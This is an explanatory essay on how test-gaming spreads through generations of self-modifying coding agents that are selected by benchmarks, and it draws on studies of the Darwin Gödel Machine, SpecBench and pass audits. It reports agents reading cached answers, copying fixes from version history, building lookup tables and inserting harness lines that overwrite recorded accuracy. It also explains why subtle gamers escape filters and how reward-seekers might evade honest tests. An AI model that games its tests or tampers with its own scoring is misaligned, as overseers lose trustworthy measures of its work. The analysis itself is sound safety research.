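# How test-gaming spreads through generations of self-modifying AI agents filtered by tests

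## Self-modifying agents and the tests that select them

An AI agent is a large language model together with the program that lets the model act. That program, called the harness (some researchers call it a scaffold), writes the model's prompts, gives it tools such as a command line, stores its notes and ends the session when the work looks finished. Because a harness is ordinary code and language models can write code, an agent can rewrite its own harness. Self-modifying agents do this repeatedly. Each rewrite produces a new version, or variant, and a filter made up of one or more tests determines which variants survive and have descendants.

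Suppose an engineer leaves such a system running and returns to find an agent with a lineage depth of forty, meaning it is forty accepted modifications away from the first agent. Every version along the way passed a set of coding tests. How likely is the last one to be good at coding?

Forty passes can be weaker evidence of coding skill than they appear, because a variant can also pass a coding test by finding the answers on the machine. If the code that finds them is in the harness, the variant's descendants inherit it, and each later pass is weak evidence of coding skill. How far the engineer should trust the last agent depends on how often rewriting produces such variants, how often the tests catch them, and how long the lineage has run.

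### One cycle of the Darwin Gödel Machine

*Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) presents a system that later work on self-modifying agents often uses as a point of comparison. Half of the name comes from the Gödel machine, a theoretical design by the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber for a program that rewrites itself only after proving that the rewrite will help. Real coding agents can't produce such proofs, so Zhang and colleagues used a benchmark instead. This makes the system practical, but it also makes gaming possible, because an agent can get a high score without the skill the benchmark is meant to measure.

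The run starts with one agent, a language model that can use a command line and a crude file editor. The model's weights never change. Each of the run's 80 iterations generates one new agent.

An iteration begins with the choice of a parent. The archive holds all the working agents found so far, and every agent in it is eligible unless its score is already perfect. The system draws at random, with weights that favour high scorers and agents with few children:

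weight = 1 / (1 + e^(−10(s − 0.5))) × 1 / (1 + n)

Here s is the share of benchmark tasks that the agent solved and n is the number of its children that can still edit code. A childless agent that solved 50% of its tasks has a weight of 0.5, and one that solved 20% has a weight of about 0.047, so the system picks the stronger agent about ten times as often. Once the stronger agent has nine children that can still edit code, the two agents' weights are roughly equal.

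A second language model then reads the log of a task the parent failed and proposes one general improvement, which the parent writes into its own code. The second model also sees the benchmark's private tests. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that hard-coding the solutions would be an easy way to score well. They checked logs and modifications by hand and saw no sign of it. However, Wang, Zhang and Shao (2026) later flagged tampering in the system's published runs in *Auditing Harness Tampering in Self-Improving Agents*.

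The child then takes the benchmark. On SWE-bench, a collection of real issues from open-source Python projects, it first gets 10 tasks. If it can edit code at all, it gets 50 more, and a child that solves over 40% of those 60 and ranks in the archive's top two gets another 140. A child enters the archive if it compiles and can still edit a codebase, even if its score is poor. In the SWE-bench run, 51.3% of children met this low bar. After admission, the score strongly affects which agents become parents.

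After 80 iterations, the share of SWE-bench tasks solved rose from 20.0% for the starting agent to 50.0% for the best one. On Polyglot, a benchmark of smaller tasks in several programming languages, it rose from 14.2% to 30.7%. In *Evaluation-Free Recursive Self-Improvement for Coding Agents*, Ren, Rong and colleagues (2026) ran the procedure on 60 tasks from another benchmark, SWE-bench Pro, and raised an agent's score from 60.0% to 86.7%.

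The best reason to think that the 2025 gains were largely real is that some of them transferred. The agent that evolved on SWE-bench scored 28.9% on Polyglot, twice the starting agent's score, although Polyglot had played no part in its selection. A trick that worked only on SWE-bench could not have produced that improvement. The evidence from the agent that evolved on Polyglot is less reassuring. It evolved with OpenAI's o3-mini as its underlying model, and when Zhang and colleagues swapped in Claude 3.5 Sonnet, it scored 33.3%, compared with 32.0% for the starting agent with the same model. Most of its gain seems to have depended on o3-mini.

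### Archives and single incumbents

Many systems keep only the best version so far, called the incumbent, instead of an archive. They try a change to the incumbent and keep it only if it passes the tests. *Harnesses That Improve Themselves* (Shah and Kathrotia, 2026) describes such loops as economical and easy to audit but prone to getting stuck, because early design choices constrain later ones. The AI researcher Andrej Karpathy's "autoresearch" loop follows the same rule, but its agent rewrites the training script of a small language model instead of itself. Fortune (2026) reported that the loop ran 700 experiments in two days and found 20 improvements.

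Keeping an archive of earlier agents can keep the search from getting stuck. In the SWE-bench run, two ancestors of the best agent, at iterations 4 and 56, scored lower than their parents, so a loop that kept only improvements would have discarded them. Sakana AI's *The Darwin Gödel Machine*, the developers' own summary, likewise credits some weaker ancestors with features that led to later breakthroughs. When Zhang and colleagues changed the system so that it always branched from the top scorer, it reached 39.7% on SWE-bench instead of 50.0%. When they kept only the latest working version, it reached 23.0%. The exact size of these gaps is somewhat uncertain, because one SWE-bench run cost about $22,000 and the repeat runs they report are on Polyglot (three runs, with a standard deviation of 2.3 points).

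Both designs select on measured scores. *Self-Evolving Agent Harness* (2026) concludes that either can therefore accept changes that merely overfit the tests.

ELITE, a system proposed by Ren and colleagues, modifies agents without selecting them by benchmark score. It writes several alternative changes to the same parent, compares the resulting code, and merges the compatible parts into one descendant. The only filter is a set of mechanical checks that the result runs, so a variant gains no advantage from scoring well on the benchmark. ELITE reached 85.6% on the tasks where the Darwin Gödel Machine reached 86.7%, a gap of less than one task in sixty. This is one result in one setting, but it suggests that self-modification does not require selection by score.

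### What descendants inherit

*Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (Ren, Chen et al., 2026) divides an agent into the weights of its model and a scaffold of prompts, memory, tools and control logic. All of these last from one task to the next, whereas the system typically discards the agent's plan and working notes when a task ends.

Descendants inherit the parts of an agent that persist. In the Darwin Gödel Machine, they inherit only the harness, because the model stays frozen. The same is true of *DarwinX* (2026), a later system whose harness includes the notes and distilled lessons that an agent has built up. Weights can change too, and the survey *Self-Evolving Coding Agents* (2026) gives the evolution of models its own branch. Inheritance also doesn't have to run strictly from parent to child. *Mendel Gödel Machine* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) adds a kind of edit that draws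 on the record of an agent from a different lineage, so a trick could in principle spread from one lineage to another.

An agent's children do not inherit its luck on the tests. A language model may solve a task on one attempt and fail it on the next, so scores are noisy, and the highest of many noisy scores is usually partly due to chance. The Polyglot run gives a likely example. Its best agent solved 38.0% of the 50 tasks that guided the search but 30.7% of the full benchmark, while the starting agent scored about the same on both (14.0% and 14.2%). A score on 50 tasks has a standard error of about seven points, so a lucky gain of this size would not be unusual. A parent with a lucky score can be given more children than its skill justifies, but each child is tested afresh. *DarwinX* guards against lucky parents by re-testing variants before they can guide the search.

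### Genuine variants, gamers and plain failures

The intended property is what the test is meant to find, which in these examples is coding skill, and a genuine variant has it. One modification in the Darwin Gödel Machine, for instance, helps on any codebase because it lets the agent replace a particular string in a file, while the original tool could only overwrite the whole file.

A gamer lacks the intended property but has a heritable tendency to pass the test anyway. Shah and Kathrotia report that coding agents routinely search a project's version history for the fix a human programmer once wrote. A variant is a gamer if its harness runs that search at the start of every task and it can do little without it. It may pass nearly every test but fail on the first bug that nobody has fixed yet. They also describe evolved programs that are little more than lookup tables, which pass every visible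 check but fail completely on inputs held back during evolution.

A plain failure has neither the property the test is meant to detect nor a trick for passing without it. For example, a modification might shorten long command output to save space and cut off the error message that the agent needs. The modified agent then passes only when it guesses correctly.

Real variants don't fit neatly into three kinds. As an example of tampering, Wang and colleagues give a harness change that is mostly harmless but contains two lines that overwrite the recorded accuracy with 1.0. (The Darwin Gödel Machine's rule for choosing parents would exclude a variant with a perfect score, but one that wrote 0.9 would have a very good chance of being chosen.) An agent can be a competent programmer and still carry lines like these. Sorting variants requires deciding how much skill counts as having the property,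 and the calculations assume that decision has already been made.

If an agent stumbles on an answer during a hard task and uses it, but nothing in its harness changes as a result, its children are no more likely to do the same than any other agent's children. Wang and colleagues distinguish tampering with a harness from cheating within a single episode because later versions inherit the altered harness, and the damage can build up.

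Memory is a borderline case. If the agent writes "check the version history first" into notes that its descendants carry, the act becomes heritable. The frozen model may also have some inclination to cheat, but every variant inherits it equally, so selection can act only where some harnesses encourage cheating more than others.

### The three conditions for selection

A few symbols make it possible to state when gaming spreads.

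| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| a | Chance that a genuine variant passes one round of testing |
| b | Chance that a gamer passes one round; 1 − b is the catch rate |
| c | Chance that a plain failure passes one round |
| w | Pass ratio, b divided by a |
| u | Gaming mutation rate: chance that modifying a genuine variant yields a gamer |
| v | Reversion rate: chance that modifying a gamer yields a genuine variant |
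| x | Gamer share: fraction of variants that are gamers, either before or after the filter |

For example, if genuine variants pass the test with probability a = 0.8 and gamers pass with probability b = 0.6, the test rejects 40% of gamers. Then w = b/a = 0.75, so gamers pass three quarters as often as genuine variants. If better tricks raise b to 0.9, w rises to 1.125, and the test rejects 10% of gamers but 20% of genuine variants.

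In a loop with a single incumbent, the incumbent at any moment either is a gamer or is not. The gamer share x can then only mean the proportion of gamers across many runs, or the chance that the incumbent in one run is a gamer. An archive holds gamers and genuine variants side by side, so x is the fraction of its members that are gamers.

In *The Units of Selection* (1970), the biologist Richard Lewontin gave what became the standard conditions for selection to change a population. Individuals must differ, the differences must affect survival and reproduction, and offspring must resemble their parents in the relevant way. The conditions require no particular mechanism of inheritance, so genes, culture and, it seems, copied code can all satisfy them. *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023) applied the three conditions to AI agents in general.

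In *Conditions for Evolution by Natural Selection*, the philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith (2007) refined the conditions in two ways that matter for agents. Lewontin's 1970 wording requires fitness itself to be heritable, but a heritable trait that affects fitness is enough. Variation also does not have to be random, which answers the objection that code changes are deliberate attempts at improvement rather than copying errors.

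The Darwin Gödel Machine's cycle meets all three conditions. Rewriting supplies the variation, and some of that variation will be gaming as long as u is above zero. Children inherit traits because each child is its parent's code plus a change. For gaming to be inherited, a gamer's child must be more likely to be a gamer than a genuine variant's child is. Leaving plain failures aside, these two chances are 1 − v and u, so 1 − v must exceed u. With the illustrative values u = 0.02 and v = 0.05, the chances are 95% and 2%.

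Unequal survival means that w differs from 1. The Darwin Gödel Machine has no single pass mark for skill, so the nearest thing to w is the ratio between two agents' chances of becoming parents. By the formula above, an agent that raises its score from 20% to 50% by gaming becomes about ten times as likely to be a parent, at least until it has many children. If w is below 1, selection works against gaming, so meeting the three conditions guarantees only that the tests push the share of gamers up or down. Scholars dispute whether selection by a human-written test counts as natural selection, but the arithmetic is the same either way.

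The first agent in an archive can still become a parent at iteration 80, so the population does not reproduce all at once, one generation after another. Godfrey-Smith points out that many summaries of natural selection assume populations do. Counting generations by lineage depth, with each accepted modification as one step, avoids most of this problem. Two agents from the same iteration may then belong to quite different generations.

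## What one round of testing does to the share of gamers

A lineage is a long series of test rounds. The simplest starting point is one round with no rewriting. A batch of variants takes a test, some pass, and the mix of survivors usually differs from that of the original batch.

### From starting shares to survivors

Before the test, let g be the share of genuine variants, x the share of gamers and f the share of plain failures, so that g + x + f = 1. Out of N variants, Nx are gamers. Each passes with probability b, so on average Nxb gamers survive. By the same reasoning, Nga genuine variants and Nfc plain failures survive. Dividing the surviving gamers by all the survivors cancels N:

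gamer share after the filter = xb / (ga + xb + fc)

This is Bayes' rule, which uses the chance that a gamer passes to calculate the chance that a variant that passed is a gamer. The denominator is the pass rate of the whole batch, so the share of gamers grows whenever they pass more often than the average variant. This can happen even when the test rejects most gamers. For example, if a test rejects 80% of gamers but only 10% of the whole batch passes, the share of gamers doubles.

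Comparing gamers with genuine variants alone is simpler, because the denominator cancels as well:

gamers per genuine variant after the filter = (x / g) × w

Neither f nor c appears here. The test changes the ratio of gamers to genuine variants only if the pass ratio w differs from 1, no matter how many plain failures it removes.

### Two meanings of "sensitivity"

In medicine, the sensitivity of a test is the share of people with a disease whom the test correctly flags. The term is ambiguous for a test of agents, which can be used to detect either coding skill or cheating. If the test is used to detect skill, its sensitivity is a, the share of skilled variants that pass. If it is used to detect cheating, its sensitivity is 1 − b, the share of gamers that it catches.

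*Calibrating alignment evals*, a post about testing whether models are safe, uses "sensitivity" for the share of misaligned models that a test catches, and argues that a 97% pass rate means little until one knows the sensitivity. As an example with invented numbers, suppose 97% of a batch of models pass, including every aligned model. If the test catches 60% of misaligned models, then 5% of the batch was misaligned and about 2% of the models that passed are misaligned. If it catches 99%, only about 0.03% of the models that passed are misaligned.

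A high a says nothing about 1 − b. A test that every variant passes has perfect sensitivity to skill and none to gaming.

### A batch of 1,000 variants

This example uses made-up numbers. Of 1,000 variants, 90 are genuine, 10 are gamers and 900 are plain failures. Genuine variants and gamers both pass 90% of the time, and plain failures pass by luck 5% of the time.

| Type | Before the test | Pass rate | Survivors | Share before | Share after |
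|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gamers | 10 | 0.9 | 9 | 1% | 6.7% |
| Genuine variants | 90 | 0.9 | 81 | 9% | 60% |
| Plain failures | 900 | 0.05 | 45 | 90% | 33.3% |

By most standards this is a good test, since it raises the share of genuine variants from 9% to 60%. But it also raises the share of gamers by the same factor, from 1% to 6.7%, so there is still one gamer for every nine genuine variants. A second round, with no rewriting in between, would raise the gamer share to 9.7%.

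So a test can raise the ratio of gamers to plain failures without raising the ratio of gamers to genuine variants. Such a test works very well for an engineer who wants to avoid incompetent agents, but it doesn't help distinguish a skilled agent from one that only looks skilled, because w is exactly 1.

### When the property is rare or hard to attain

Suppose the skill is ten times rarer, so only 9 of the 1,000 variants are genuine, while there are still 10 gamers. The gamers now outnumber the genuine variants both before and after the test. A harder test also changes the pass rates. Plain failures pass by luck less often, and genuine variants may start to fail, but a variant that looks up the answers may pass just as often as before. The table adds these changes one at a time, again with invented numbers.

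| Case | Gamers among survivors | Genuine variants among survivors | Gamers per 100 genuine variants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original example | 6.7% | 60% | 11 |
| Only 9 genuine variants | 13.6% | 12.2% | 111 |
| c also falls to 0.005 | 40.9% | 36.8% | 111 |
| a also falls to 0.5 | 48.9% | 24.5% | 200 |

Lowering c triples the share of genuine variants among the survivors, which makes the survivors better on the whole, but it also triples the share of gamers. Lowering a is the only change here that raises w, from 1 to 1.8, and so makes the test favour gamers over genuine variants.

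The same arithmetic applies to tests for safe behaviour. *Validating against a misalignment detector is very different*, a post on the Alignment Forum, describes a hypothetical developer who trains models from a list of ideas, 10% of which produce an aligned model. If 90% of aligned models and 10% of misaligned ones pass the test, half of the models that pass are aligned. If only 1% of the ideas produce an aligned model, and aligned models are only twice as likely as misaligned ones to pass, 2% of the models that pass are aligned.

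Both calculations assume that the test doesn't affect which candidates turn up. The post illustrates this with two people who each want to give a million pounds to someone who speaks French. Alice stops strangers in the street and asks them to translate a sentence, and whoever manages it probably speaks French. Bob puts up a poster announcing the sentence and the prize, so the first passer-by who doesn't speak French gets the translation from ChatGPT. Bayes' rule still holds for Bob, but the poster has turned people who would have failed into gamers, so the pass rates from Alice's street no longer apply.

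Self-modifying agents fall between the two. Some rewrites are close to random attempts, but the model that proposes changes in the Darwin Gödel Machine sees the private tests, which looks more like Bob's poster. Values of x and b from variants that never saw the test are probably too low for such a system.

### Visible and hidden tests

Measuring b or c requires knowing which passing variants lack the property, and the test they passed can't show that. One approach is to give the agent one set of tests and keep another set hidden. *SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) does this for 30 programming tasks, from a parser of about 1,500 lines to an operating system kernel of about 110,000. The agent gets a written specification and visible tests that each test one feature, while the hidden tests combine features. For a database, the visible tests check joining tables, grouping rows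 and filtering groups separately, and a hidden test might need all three in one query. The specification already requires these combinations, so a correct program should do equally well on both sets. The gap between the two pass rates measures how far the visible score overstates the program's quality.

Every frontier agent scored nearly perfectly on the visible tests, but the gap remained. It was wider for weaker models and for larger programs, although program size accounted for only about a fifth of the variation in the trend Zhao and colleagues fitted.

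In one run, selection favoured a gamer. While searching for a C compiler, an agent wrote a real one of 7,900 lines that scored 53% on the visible tests and 43% on the hidden ones. It also wrote a 2,900-line lookup table of precomputed outputs, which scored 97% on the visible tests and 0% on the hidden ones. The search kept the lookup table. Treating the visible scores as pass rates gives a w of about 1.8. This single pair of programs shows that w can be that high, but not how often it is.

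Deliberate exploits were rare, and most of the gap came from programs whose features worked separately but not together. One database, for example, scored 100% on the visible tests and 35% on the hidden ones. Such programs are closer to plain failures, and narrow visible tests give them a high c. Zhao and colleagues also used a different set of tests on a C compiler that Claude Opus 4.6 had written under human supervision. It scored 97.8% on the visible tests and 83.3% on the hidden ones. The drop involved no gaming and occurred mainly because the compiler accepted invalid programs that it should have rejected. The SpecBench gap therefore mixes the effects of b and c. It also measures programs that agents wrote, so it gives no base rate for gamers among the agents themselves.

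### Gains on the proxy but not on the real task

Zhao and colleagues reprint an earlier version of the study as an appendix. That version counted outcomes instead of measuring a gap. It used 43 tasks from KernelBench, which involve speeding up small pieces of GPU code called kernels, and 10 from ALE-Bench, which are optimisation problems such as scheduling and packing. Agents built on three frontier models edited code for 100 steps and saw only a proxy score. For KernelBench, the proxy was the kernel's speed in isolation, and the real measure was the speed of training a whole model using that kernel. For ALE-Bench, the proxy was the score on a small set of test cases, and the real measure was the score on the full hidden set.

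On KernelBench, 73.8% of the optimisations improved the proxy without improving the real measure, compared with 46.8% on ALE-Bench. These figures include runs in which the agent periodically criticised its own work. Without that step, the rates were 78.5% on KernelBench and 44.1% on ALE-Bench.

The percentages are shares of all optimisations, not just of those that passed. Each is an estimate of xb + fc, the false passes of both kinds, which comes to 54 in 1,000, or 5.4%, in the 1,000-variant example. If 73.8% of the KernelBench optimisations were false passes, at most about a quarter can have been real improvements, so at least about three quarters of those that looked like improvements were not.

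The figure can't separate x from f or b from c, and it doesn't include a. Some of these optimisations were probably honest attempts that didn't help, since a kernel can be faster on its own and make no difference to a large program. The 73.8% isn't a starting share either, because each optimisation came from a long search that kept favouring high proxy scores. On KernelBench, the gap between the rates of proxy success and real success grew from 26.4 percentage points at step 10 to 57.8 at step 100. The rate can also fall. *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents* (Srikanth, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) reports a drop from 55% to 32% on a similar measure, along a lineage selected on hidden scores.

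Hidden tests may also be a poor way to identify gaming. *EvilGenie* (Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld, 2025) compared several detection methods on programming problems. A language model judge caught the unambiguous cases well, and hidden tests added very little.

### Sorting the passes

*Maintaining Benchmarks Against Increasingly Capable Agents* (Luo, Luu and colleagues, 2026) used such judges to audit 3,810 passing runs. It classified each pass as legitimate, gamed if there was evidence of deliberate exploitation, or unearned if there was no such evidence. This comes close to separating the survivors into genuine variants, gamers and plain failures, which hidden tests can't do.

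On SWE-Bench Pro, Luo and colleagues counted a task as gamed if any passing attempt at it was gamed. By that count, Claude Opus 4.7 gamed 24% of the tasks it passed in the comparison, Claude Fable 5 gamed 73%, Fable 5.1 gamed 11%, and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra gamed none. The models didn't all have the same access to version history and the internet, so the differences may be due as much to the setup as to the models.

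These figures are roughly the share of gamers after the filter, except that they count single runs instead of heritable variants. They don't determine b, c or the starting share, because nobody judged the runs that failed. If 73% of passes are gamed, gaming may be common and often caught, or less common and almost never caught.

The audit also gives a reason not to treat every gamed pass as the work of a gamer, who by definition lacks the skill. Fable 5 gamed 36 tasks in the audit. Fable 5.1 failed 12 of those but passed at least 20 without gaming, so Fable 5 may have been able to do some of the tasks it gamed.

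### Agents that read cached answers

Better evidence on b comes from a case where gaming worked every time. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (Wahi, 2026) describes loops that improve agents' instructions for jobs such as reviewing contracts. In some early runs, the agents could read cached answers, and they reported a score of 100% on a set of 47 contract cases. The same agent setup scored 68.1% in a clean sandbox. Agents that read the answers also scored 100% on five other sets, and clean scores across all six sets ranged from 35.3% to 88.9%.

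So b was about 1 per case when the agents could access the answers. The clean score is a rough estimate of a per case, which puts b/a at about 1.5 on the contract set and between 1.1 and 2.8 across the six sets. These ratios come from single runs on sets of 9 to 47 cases. The clean sandbox also removed the agents' file tools, which may have made them fail some cases they could have passed honestly and so inflated the ratio. Wahi compares runs already known to have used the answers, so the figures don't measure the base rate of gaming or c.

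The pass rate per case also differs from the pass rate per variant, and a modest advantage on each case can become a very large one over a whole round. Suppose the loop kept only variants that scored at least 90% on the 47 cases. A variant that read the answers would always survive, while an honest one with a 68.1% chance of passing each case would survive less than once in a thousand attempts.

### Wrong work that passes and good work that fails

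There is more evidence for c, most of it on single patches. *SWE-ABS* (Yu, Cao and colleagues, 2026) strengthened the tests of SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 SWE-bench problems that engineers had screened for fairness. The stronger tests rejected 2,184 of the 11,041 patches that had passed the original tests, or about one in five. That is the share of passing patches that were wrong, whereas c is the share of wrong patches that pass. The patches came from 30 agents. If each agent tried every problem once, they made 15,000 attempts, of which 3,959 failed the original tests. If all of those were wrong, 2,184 of 6,143 wrong patches passed, which puts c at about 0.36 per problem. If some of the failed patches were correct, c was higher.

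Other tests let fewer wrong patches through. *Precise Debugging Benchmark* (2026) reports that only 4 of 216 passing patches that differed from the reference fix were wrong. Its tasks start from nearly correct code, which leaves less room for error. *Veritas* (2026) describes an attempt to fool a set of hand-written tests by deleting one piece at a time from a correct patch. On 36 of 106 tasks, at least one of these incomplete patches still received a full score. This figure doesn't measure how often real agents write such patches.

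Luck matters less when a test has many tasks. With 60 tasks and a pass mark of 30, a variant with a 36% chance on each task would pass the round about 2% of the time. A variant using a trick that works on 90% of tasks would still pass almost every time, so a longer test of the same kind lowers c but barely changes b.

Tests also reject good work, which lowers a. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports that reviewers found serious flaws in 59.4% of 138 problems that its o3 model did not reliably solve, most often tests that required details the problem description had left open. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, a later audit, estimates that about 30% of SWE-Bench Pro tasks are broken, some by overly strict tests, which lower a, and others by tests with too little coverage, which raise c. Neither audit gives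 a value for a, because both count problems rather than variants, and the 59.4% comes from problems chosen because a strong model kept failing them. *From Dead Code and Static Requirements to Working Engines* (2026) reports that 24 of 28 defects in a different set of tests rejected good work and 2 accepted bad work.

Overly strict tests probably give gamers an advantage as well as adding noise. One problem in OpenAI's first audit had tests that import a function called get_annotation, which the description never mentions. A programmer who solved the problem independently would almost certainly choose another name and fail. A variant that copied the original fix from the project's history would use the right name and pass. This kind of strictness lowers a without changing b, so w goes up.

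If some of these per-task figures are applied to the batch of 1,000 (a = 0.68, b = 1 and c = 0.36), although they come from different benchmarks, the survivors are 10 gamers, about 61 genuine variants and 324 plain failures. There is now about one gamer for every six genuine variants, up from one for every nine, but gamers make up only 2.5% of the survivors because so many plain failures passed. Tests that cut c to 0.05 but still passed every gamer would raise that share to 8.6%. The starting number of 10 gamers is still a guess, because none of these studies counted how many newly modified variants were gamers before the test.

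## What repeated testing does when gaming is inherited

The batch of 1,000 variants took one test and left no descendants. When survivors have children that inherit their code, and the next round tests those children, any advantage that variants get from gaming the test compounds from round to round.

### The odds rule

One round multiplies the number of gamers per genuine variant by w. Suppose that every survivor then has the same average number of children, and that every child is of its parent's type, so u and v are both zero. (In real systems rewriting also creates new gamers, which changes where the process ends up.) Reproduction increases both types in the same proportion, so the ratio stays put until the next round multiplies it by w again. After t rounds:

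gamers per genuine variant = (x₀ / g₀) × w^t

Here x₀ and g₀ are the shares of gamers and genuine variants before the first round.

In the batch of 1,000, w was exactly 1, and two rounds raised the gamer share from 1% to 9.7%. A third round raises it to just under 10%, where it levels off because there is still one gamer for every nine genuine variants. The share rises only because the test removes plain failures. An engineer who tracked only the gamer share would see it grow almost tenfold in three rounds and might conclude that the test favours gamers over genuine variants, when it is neutral between them.

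If w is above 1, gamers take over from any starting share, but slowly at first. Suppose 0.1% of variants are gamers, the rest are genuine, and w is 1.5. The two types are equally common when w^t equals g₀/x₀, which gives t = ln(999) / ln(1.5), or about 17 rounds. After five rounds the gamer share is only 0.8%, and an audit of 100 variants would have a nearly even chance of finding no gamers. The share reaches 5.5% after ten rounds, about half after 17 and over 90% after 23. Starting with a tenth as many gamers would delay each of these points by less than six rounds, while lowering w to 1.1 would move the halfway point to round 73.

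When w is below 1, the same rule reduces the share of gamers in each round. At w = 0.75, their share falls from 10% to 0.6% in ten rounds.

We can now partly answer the engineer who came back to an agent with a lineage depth of forty. Suppose the agent's population started with one gamer for every 99 genuine variants.

| w | Gamer share after 40 rounds |
|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.015% |
| 0.95 | 0.13% |
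| 1 | 1% |
| 1.05 | 6.6% |
| 1.2 | 94% |

Forty passes almost rule out a plain failure, but their value as evidence about gaming depends on w, the ratio of gamers' pass rate to genuine variants' pass rate, which is hard to measure precisely enough. If genuine variants pass 80% of the time, gamers pass 76% of the time at w = 0.95 and 84% at w = 1.05. Telling those rates apart would take a trial with a few hundred known gamers.

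The rule also requires that descendants of variants that passed replace the variants that failed. A loop with a single incumbent instead keeps the parent when a child fails and tries again, so if no new gamers arise, a genuine incumbent is never replaced by a gaming one, or the reverse. In such a loop, a low w only slows the gaming lineages down. Also, w^t describes an average. In a population of a few dozen variants, a lone gamer with a pass rate of 0.6 has a 40% chance of disappearing in the first round, even if genuine variants pass less often.

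### Lucky passes and inherited passes

The same calculation applies to plain failures, with c/a in place of w. In the batch of 1,000, that ratio is 0.05/0.9, or about 0.056. With a 5% pass rate, the 900 plain failures shrink to 45 after one round, about two after the second and practically none after the third. A plain failure's children inherit its lack of skill, so they too can pass only by luck. The chance of five lucky passes in a row is about one in three million, while a gamer that passes 90% of the time has a 59% chance of getting through five rounds.

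After one round the two kinds of false pass look alike, and the lucky kind may be far more common. In the example, plain failures outnumber gamers by five to one after the first round, but two rounds later gamers outnumber plain failures by about 65 to one. A high rate of false passes in one round is therefore a poor guide to later rounds. If a tenth of the survivors passed by luck and the rest are genuine, one more round reduces that tenth to 0.6%, but if the same tenth are gamers with w = 1, no number of rounds will reduce it.

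All of this assumes that luck is independent in each round, which is only partly true of a benchmark. Repeating the test averages out variation between attempts at the same task. But a variant may also happen to suit the particular tasks on the test, and if every round uses the same tasks, its children will suit them too. For example, an agent that reliably wrote programs like the SpecBench database, which did well only on the visible tests, would pass those tests in every generation. Because its tendency to pass is heritable, the agent counts as a gamer by the definition used here, even though nothing in its code looks like cheating.

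### Reasons to expect a high or low pass ratio

*Fitness-Seekers*, an essay from the AI safety research organisation Redwood Research, makes the most developed argument for a high w. In the essay, a fitness-seeker is an AI that aims to do well under whatever process selects it, for example by earning a high reward in training or by being chosen for deployment. This single, simple goal applies in every context, so training may reinforce it on every task, whereas training reinforces a narrower habit only on the tasks where that habit helps.

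The essay is about motives that training builds into a model's weights. The Darwin Gödel Machine never changes the weights, but the argument seems to apply to harnesses too. An instruction to find out how each task is scored could help on every test, while a better tool for editing files helps only where editing is the difficulty. The essay excludes rote tricks, such as hardcoding the answers to faulty test cases, from fitness-seeking because they depend more on familiar circumstances. A variant that relies on such a trick is also a gamer, but its b is likely to drop when the test changes.

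A simpler reason is that cheating can be easier than doing the task. Redwood Research's *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs* (2026) reports that current AIs routinely hardcode test cases, train on the test set and play down problems in their work. It adds that misbehaviour seems especially likely on ambitious or impossible tasks, perhaps because models can't succeed at them without cheating. On an impossible task, a is close to zero, so even a trick that seldom works gives a very high w.

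Redwood Research also makes much of the case for a low w. It expects AIs that seek reward to be noticeable at first. One way to expose them is an "honest test", in which developers truthfully offer an AI full control over its own training inside an isolated container. An AI that cares only about its current reward should set that reward to the maximum, even if it knows the developers may then decline to deploy it. Developers can also keep some high-quality checks out of training and compare the results with the training scores. A reward-seeker may also try brazenly to grab a reward, since the current task is its only chance.

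These checks lower b only if developers discard the agents they expose. Redwood Research doubts that developers always will, because the misbehaviour may never look incriminating enough to make anyone stop. Honest tests can also fail if the AI doesn't believe the offer.

Gaming may also take extra effort. Redwood Research's version of this argument applies to schemers, AIs that pursue good scores only as a means to some long-term goal. A schemer needs an extra step of reasoning to connect the score to the goal. If training never makes use of that step, it may gradually disappear, leaving a plain fitness-seeker. The argument therefore predicts a change in the kind of gamer, not fewer gamers. For a self-modifying agent, gaming more obviously takes time. A harness that spends half of each session looking for leaked answers has only half left for the task. This matters when the search usually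 fails, but when the answers are in a known file, finding them takes almost no time.

None of these arguments includes a number, and they don't really conflict, because w depends on the test and the population. It can also change during a run. If genuine variants improve enough to raise a from 0.5 to 0.95, a trick whose success rate stays at 90% goes from w = 1.8 to w = 0.95, and selection no longer favors it but works against it. Similarly, in Wahi's experiments, reading cached answers gave the largest advantage on the set where clean runs did worst.

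### Selection among gamers lowers the catch rate

So far b has been the same for all gamers. In practice, some tricks are crude and others are hard to spot. If descendants inherit this difference, the test still selects against gamers, but among them it favors those whose tricks are harder to spot.

Suppose genuine variants pass 90% of the time and gamers make up 10% of the population. Nine tenths of the gamers are crude and pass 30% of the time. The other tenth are subtle and pass 95% of the time. There are no plain failures and no new gamers.

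| Rounds completed | Gamer share | Catch rate in the next round |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | 64% |
| 1 | 4.3% | 53% |
| 2 | 2.3% | 36% |
| 3 | 1.6% | 19% |
| 5 | 1.5% | 7% |
| 10 | 1.9% | 5% |
| 30 | 5% | 5% |
| 50 | 14% | 5% |
| 100 | 71% | 5% |

The gamer share falls by 85% over the first five rounds, so the filter appears to be working, but almost all of that fall comes from crude gamers dying out. Subtle gamers have a pass ratio of 0.95/0.9, or about 1.06, so they increase relative to genuine variants from the first round. An engineer who measured the catch rate at the start and assumed it would hold would miss this growth and expect a gamer share of about 0.001% by round ten.

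Nothing about the test has changed, and no variant has learned anything. The catch rate falls because it is an average over the gamers present, and the test keeps removing the ones it catches most easily. If gamers have an average pass rate of b̄ before a round, the average among those that survive it is:

new average = b̄ + (variance of b) / b̄

In the illustration, b̄ starts at 0.365 with a variance of 0.038, so the next value is 0.365 + 0.038/0.365, or 0.469. A variance is never negative, so with faithful inheritance and an unchanged test, the catch rate never rises. It falls unless all gamers pass equally often.

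A Redwood Research essay reaches a similar conclusion without the arithmetic. It argues that if developers keep removing the AIs whose misbehaviour they notice, they may end up with schemers or with "influence-seekers", which want above all to remain in use and will give up reward to avoid exposure. Training directly against honest tests might teach a reward-seeker not to believe them. The essay describes developers as choosing between deploying a visibly misaligned model, training harder against the warning signs, and losing the race to competitors. This is a forecast about future models, with no experiment behind it. The arithmetic alone shows only that if hard-to-catch gamers already exist and pass the trait on unchanged, removing the easy-to-catch ones leaves them in place.

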